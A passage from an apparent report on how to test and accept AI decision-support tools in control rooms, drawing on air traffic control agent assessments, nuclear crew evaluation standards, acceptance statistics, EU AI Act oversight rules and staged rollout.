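The verdicts on safety are the most important result. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and the assessor noted that they always did under both agents. A program that counted violations would have given both agents a perfect score. The assessor failed them because they had not ensured separation, meaning that it depended on events going as predicted. For Hawk, the assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

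Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 30,000 feet and another at 28,000 feet wants to climb to 32,000. In two minutes they will be within 5 nautical miles of each other. If the second aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will by then be 2,000 feet above the first. But if it is heavy and climbs at only 1,200 feet a minute, it will be 400 feet above. A careful controller clears it to 29,000 feet and allows the rest of the climb once the two have passed. This keeps them separated even if the climb is slow, the pilot responds late or the radio fails.

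If the aircraft happens to climb quickly in the simulator, both instructions result in the same number of violations. As with Plan A and the high-wind case, testers have to judge the decision against everything that could plausibly have happened.

Once experts have stated the standard, software can check whether decisions meet part of it. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, an agent designed to test its plans in simulation before acting. The tests vary the wind and the pilots' response times, and include 15 minutes in which no aircraft receives further instructions. Testers could run the same checks on a human controller's decisions. Mallard still has to go through the full Machine Basic Training assessment.

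Hawk's progress shows why written justifications are worth the effort. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which aircraft missed their agreed exit levels and commented that plans did not always consider the bigger picture. The developers then changed Hawk to give exit levels more priority and detect conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed level. However, the paper mentions only three final exercises for agents, so Hawk was apparently retested on exercises its developers had already read reports about, and some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

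The grades for controlling partly measure how closely an agent follows the techniques taught at the college. Carvell and colleagues attribute Hawk's higher marks in January to its expert rules, whereas Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. An instructor could therefore mark down a route that is safe and efficient but unfamiliar. There is a good argument for this, because a controller who has to take over from an agent needs to understand its plan.

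### Grading an operator and an AI together

Hawk and Falcon controlled the traffic by themselves, so the results don't show whether a controller would have noticed the six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation, or whether checking Hawk's proposals would have left them too little time for other aircraft.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), a later Bluebird study, comes a little closer. Controllers watched both agents, Hawk and Falcon, and commented aloud. The screen showed which aircraft each agent was taking into account and, for Falcon, its complete plans. Controllers criticised Hawk for treating it as a problem when one aircraft was catching up with another at only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes. Hawk can evidently be too cautious in one situation and not cautious enough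 in another. The controllers lost trust when an agent repeatedly failed to plan early, even though they could see what it was doing. But they gave comments rather than grades, and they watched the agents without working with them.

Nuclear power offers a model for grading a team. *Final Draft Examiner Standard for Requalification Simulator Crew Evaluations* (Roe, 1991) sets out the US nuclear regulator's plan for trial examinations of whole control-room crews. Each crew works through about two scenarios of an hour each. Examiners agree on critical tasks beforehand. Each task must matter for safety, give the crew a cue to act, have a measurable result and let the crew see the effect of its actions. The regulator's two examiners and the plant's own evaluators then grade the crew separately, using behavioural anchors, which describe the behaviour that earns each score.

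If the crew fails a critical task, it must get the lowest grade on at least one item, with a written reason. The whole crew fails if it gets two such grades within one competency. If it gets only one, the chief examiner decides whether it passes, based on how serious the error was. This leaves less to one person's judgement than the Bluebird assessment does.

Critical tasks also need a clear limit. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021) gives the example of starting a pump if the pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator who waits until the pressure reaches zero has still followed this instruction, so nobody can fail the task unless the examiners add the lowest acceptable pressure.

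The crew can make up for one member's mistake by still completing the critical task. The same rule would suit an operator working with an AI. If the AI proposes an unsafe climb and the controller limits it in time, the pair has succeeded. Graders should still record the AI's error, since the next controller might miss it. In the nuclear trials, the plant also had to evaluate each operator individually, and examiners adapted later individual tests to any weaknesses they saw.

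To adapt Machine Basic Training for a controller who receives AI advice, testers would have to add at least the following:

| Addition | Example |
|---|---|
| Critical tasks for the pair | Ensure separation before two aircraft are 15 nautical miles apart, whoever notices the conflict first |
| Planted bad advice | The AI proposes a climb that is safe only if the aircraft climbs quickly |
| A grade for sharing the work | The controller knows at every moment which aircraft the AI is handling |
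| A takeover | The AI stops in the middle of a plan, and the controller has to continue |
| Comparisons | The controller alone and the AI alone handle matched exercises |

Grading is a bigger obstacle than the simulator, because controllers can already take over aircraft from agents in the simulated airspace of *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*. Graders who see the controller's screen will know whether the controller had AI support, so testers could use two panels. The first would see only a replay of the traffic and the instructions to pilots, and would grade safety, controlling, planning and coordination without knowing who had support. The second would see the screens and grade how the controller used the advice.

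Each panel would need its own agreement test, and as with interview codes, a simple percentage can be misleading. Under Roe's standard, a plant's training programme is satisfactory only if the plant's evaluators and the regulator's agree on 90% of individual operators' results. If each side passed 95% of operators at random, they would agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Agreement shows little about how well graders can tell good performances from poor ones unless they have seen some of both.

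## When is the evidence good enough to put the system into service?

Even if expert graders agree perfectly, someone still has to decide which grade is high enough. As with the choice of the main measure, the company or its regulator should decide this before seeing any results.

### Setting the criteria beforehand

An acceptance criterion consists of a measure, a threshold, and a consequence if the system misses the threshold. SafeTeam recommends choosing metrics only after agreeing on who the users are, how they will use the system, and what counts as success.

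Each threshold also needs a justification. The NRC lists four kinds in its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), better known as NUREG-0711. The examples here are for the test case with line 14:

| Basis | Where the threshold comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Engineering analysis | The operator decides by 13:00, because redispatch needs two hours |
| Benchmark | One existing system that counts as acceptable | Operators find a safe plan at least as often as with the present software |
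| Norm | Many earlier systems | Usability is no lower than for most earlier control-room tools |
| Expert judgement | Specialists in the field | Instructors consider the handover to the supervisor satisfactory |

A small test will often find no significant difference between the new tool and the old software, but this doesn't show that the new tool is as good. Testers should decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable, then show that any drop is smaller than that. If operators succeed in 90% of sessions with either tool, ruling out a drop of five percentage points takes about 445 sessions with each (at 80% power and a one-sided 5% significance threshold).

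NUREG-0711 also requires applicants to label each measure as pass/fail, if it determines whether the design is acceptable, or diagnostic, if it helps explain what went wrong. Safety measures should be pass/fail, each with its own condition for passing, because averaging would let good results on other measures offset a dangerous one.

In this invented example, 24 operators work without a new tool and another 24 work with it, one session each. All measures run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

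| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Condition for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions made before the deadline | 80 | 95 | At least 90 |
| Cheapest safe plan chosen | 50 | 80 | None |
| Low workload (100 minus NASA-TLX) | 45 | 60 | None |
| Usability | 60 | 85 | None |
| Situation awareness | 70 | 75 | None |
| Sessions without switching near a maintenance crew | 100 | 83 | 100 |
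| **Average** | **68** | **80** | |

The tool fails because 4 of the 24 operators using it confirmed a plan that involved switching at a location where people were working. It fails even though the average rises by 12 points and five of the six measures improve. Giving safety more weight in the average doesn't solve the problem, since the tool would still come out ahead if the safety measure counted five times as much as each of the others.

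### What eight successes out of eight show

Suppose the developers fix the fault, and eight operators then handle the case correctly. If each operator had a 31% chance of failing, all eight would still succeed about one time in 20 (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). The test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. With n independent successes and no failures, the one-sided upper bound is:

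Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The true failure rate may well be far lower than the upper bound. If testers see one failure, they need 93 sessions instead of 59 to show that the rate is below 5%.

Having each of the eight operators handle ten similar cases gives 80 sessions, which would lower the bound to 4% if the sessions were independent. They aren't, because an operator who never opens the maintenance log will miss the crew every time. If results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.5, the 80 sessions provide about as much information as 15 independent ones, and the bound is nearly 20%.

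A company might fairly object that the eight operators are not a sample of people because, like the eight GridOptions users at TenneT, they are everyone who uses the tool. The test then shows, with no statistical uncertainty, that the present staff handled this case on the day of the test.

However, the company wants to know about future decisions. If each operator faces a similar problem 25 times a year, the group will make 200 such decisions a year, some of them at night, during storms or with a colleague off sick. The test covered eight decisions on quiet afternoons. If two operators retire next year and are replaced, a quarter of the group will be untested. New operators can take the same test cases during training, which adds to the evidence.

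For rare but dangerous errors, adding a technical safeguard is usually better than relying on a small test. The software could refuse to propose switching in any substation where the log shows a crew. Testers can run this rule on 3,000 simulated cases in a night, without operators. They would still have to test what happens when the log is wrong.

### How nuclear power and aviation decide

NUREG-0711 describes the most detailed of these procedures. Its final test, integrated system validation, covers the screens, software, procedures and crew together, usually in a full simulator. The method goes back to *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997). The NRC expects the following, among other things:

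- The people who run the validation have never worked on the design.
- Participants are representative of the real staff, so licensed operators take part rather than instructors or engineers.
- Nobody takes part who belongs to the design organisation, joined an earlier evaluation or was chosen for being good.
- Participants train until their performance stops changing, but not on the test scenarios.
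- The results leave a margin, because performance in real operation may vary more than in the test.
- The applicant resolves every problem that a pass/fail measure reveals before the design is accepted.

The applicant also has to give statistical and logical reasons why performance will be acceptable in service, and document the limits of the test. One of the NRC's examples of such a limit is the absence of conflicts between safety and production; shutting down a simulated plant loses no money.

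A small control room may be unable to follow the rules on participants. Users of GridOptions helped develop it, so excluding everyone involved would leave hardly anyone to test. Operators from a neighbouring company could take part instead, but they wouldn't know the grid. A reasonable compromise is to test both groups and report their results separately.

Idaho National Laboratory recommends verification and validation throughout the design process, because waiting for the final validation to find problems is expensive. ISO 11064-7, an international standard from 2006, also treats evaluation as part of the whole design process. It covers control centres in any industry, so grid and railway companies can use it. Its principles help them plan an evaluation, but they still have to set their own thresholds for an AI tool.

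Europe's aviation rules for AI are unfinished. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover human factors for AI assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, covers cockpits and air traffic control centres.

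Human readiness levels offer a common scale for such evidence. Engineers have long rated technology from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's 2021 standard, ANSI/HFES 400, does the same for how ready a system is for the people who will use it:

| Level | Evidence, in simplified form |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Research on human performance, and design requirements based on it |
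| 4–5 | Models, and tests of prototypes on parts of the task |
| 6 | The mature design works in a realistic simulator or a real setting |
| 7 | Representative users have tested it in the operational environment |
| 8 | The complete system has passed its tests and has approval for operation |
| 9 | People use it successfully in operation, with systematic monitoring |

The scale can reveal a mismatch, such as a tool whose software has run reliably for years while its users have only tried a prototype on part of their task. But a level describes the kind of testing done, not how well it went, so a company still needs acceptance criteria at every level.

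### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design the AI systems it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Hupont, De Moor and colleagues point out that, besides providing an override button, the interface should help operators recognise when to step in and avoid automation bias. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

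Having an operator approve every plan doesn't show that the oversight works. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures people without any evidence of what the human contributes. A test with planted errors would provide such evidence.

Whether the Act classifies a control-room tool as high-risk depends on the industry:

| Control room | Position under the Act |
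|---|---|
| Electricity, gas, water, heating | High-risk if the tool is a safety component and the state has designated the company as a critical entity |
| Nuclear energy production | Outside this category, although electrical parts of a nuclear plant may be covered |
| Air traffic and railways | Mainly under the rules of their own sectors |
| Chemical plants | Not on the list of critical infrastructure |

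"Safety component" is the difficult term. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines it as a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Functions that only assist users or optimise performance don't count as safety functions. The provider determines the intended purpose, so describing a tool as "overload prevention" rather than "cost optimisation" could affect how the law treats it.

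The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give power-grid examples that are hard to reconcile. They classify software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it warns the control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads in time. The Commission reasons that the warning is only one of several precautions and that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. But this reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which become dangerous if operators have come to rely on the software and no longer look for problems themselves.

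None of the electricity examples is a tool that proposes switching plans. GridOptions would probably fall outside the high-risk class under the draft's reasoning, because it adds to the operator's options and doesn't act by itself. A provider that sells such a tool specifically to prevent dangerous overloads could conclude that it is high-risk.

The requirements for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, postponed from 2 August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems in service before then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains. A tool introduced in 2026 could therefore run for years without having to meet Article 14.

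Providers also have little official guidance on how to prove compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are still in development. Grid companies that want to test human oversight now will have to write their own criteria, and NUREG-0711 is a good place to start.

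### From silent running to daily use

A simulator can't reproduce everything that happens in a real control room, so a company should introduce the tool in stages and set criteria for moving from each stage to the next.

In silent running, the tool receives live data, but operators don't see its advice. If it produces 20 recommendations a day, the company has 1,800 after 90 days. Software can check whether each recommendation would have kept the lines within their limits, and experts can review the cases in which the tool and the operator disagreed. They should also check some cases in which both agreed, since both may have been wrong. Silent running reveals missing data and false alarms, but not how operators would respond to the advice. Testers can also plant the tool's real mistakes in later simulator sessions.

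Next, operators can receive advice during a limited number of shifts. Day-ahead planning is a sensible place to start because there is time to correct a bad plan, and an extra operator should be on duty. The company can compare these shifts fairly with shifts without the tool if it chooses them at random, but it will learn little about storms if it chooses only quiet weekdays. It should also decide in advance what would stop the trial, such as one confirmed case of a plan that called for switching near a crew. The FAA's limited launch of SMART reduces the risk in a similar way.

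The old tools should stay available during this stage. The NRC notes that people under stress often prefer the equipment they know, and that the old system can serve as a backup. But keeping both systems adds clutter, and they may show different values for the same quantity. Teamwork can also suffer if one operator uses the old screen and a colleague uses the new one.

Once the tool is in regular use, the company has to keep measuring. Hupont and colleagues suggest recording how often human interventions improve the outcome. A sudden change in the number of errors is also a useful signal. If operators make 200 decisions a month with the tool and 2% are normally wrong, the company should expect about four errors a month. Nine or more would occur by chance only about once in 50 months, so nine would be a sensible threshold for investigating.

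Regular simulator sessions with planted errors can show whether operators still catch bad advice, and sessions without the tool can show whether their own skills have declined.

### What to retest after a change

A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the old version is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, but operators know its weak spots and catch eight of the errors. The new version is wrong in five cases, but in unfamiliar ways, and operators catch one. If operators follow all the correct advice, the number of bad decisions rises from two to four. Testing the algorithm alone would show that its error rate had halved but would miss this increase.

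Under NUREG-0711, a change to a nuclear control room calls for a new validation if it may alter the operators' tasks, make those tasks more demanding, or affect screens and procedures in ways that could impair performance. Minor changes may not need one. For an AI tool, this could mean:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| A clearer label | A short check that operators find and understand it |
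| A retrained model | All test cases without operators, then sessions with operators on cases where the advice has changed |
| A new order of plans or new explanations | Whether operators still accept good advice and reject bad advice |
| Access to the maintenance log | Cases in which the log is incomplete, because operators may stop checking it themselves |

The NRC warns that a series of small modifications can leave a control room with inconsistent screens and operators who have had too little training on them. Similarly, a company that exempts each minor update from testing may end up with a very different tool that nobody has tested as a whole. It should therefore repeat the full test at fixed intervals, such as once a year, even if no single update seemed to require it.

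If the tool uses a language model from an outside supplier, the contract should require the supplier to give notice before replacing the model. Otherwise, the control room could run an untested version without knowing it.
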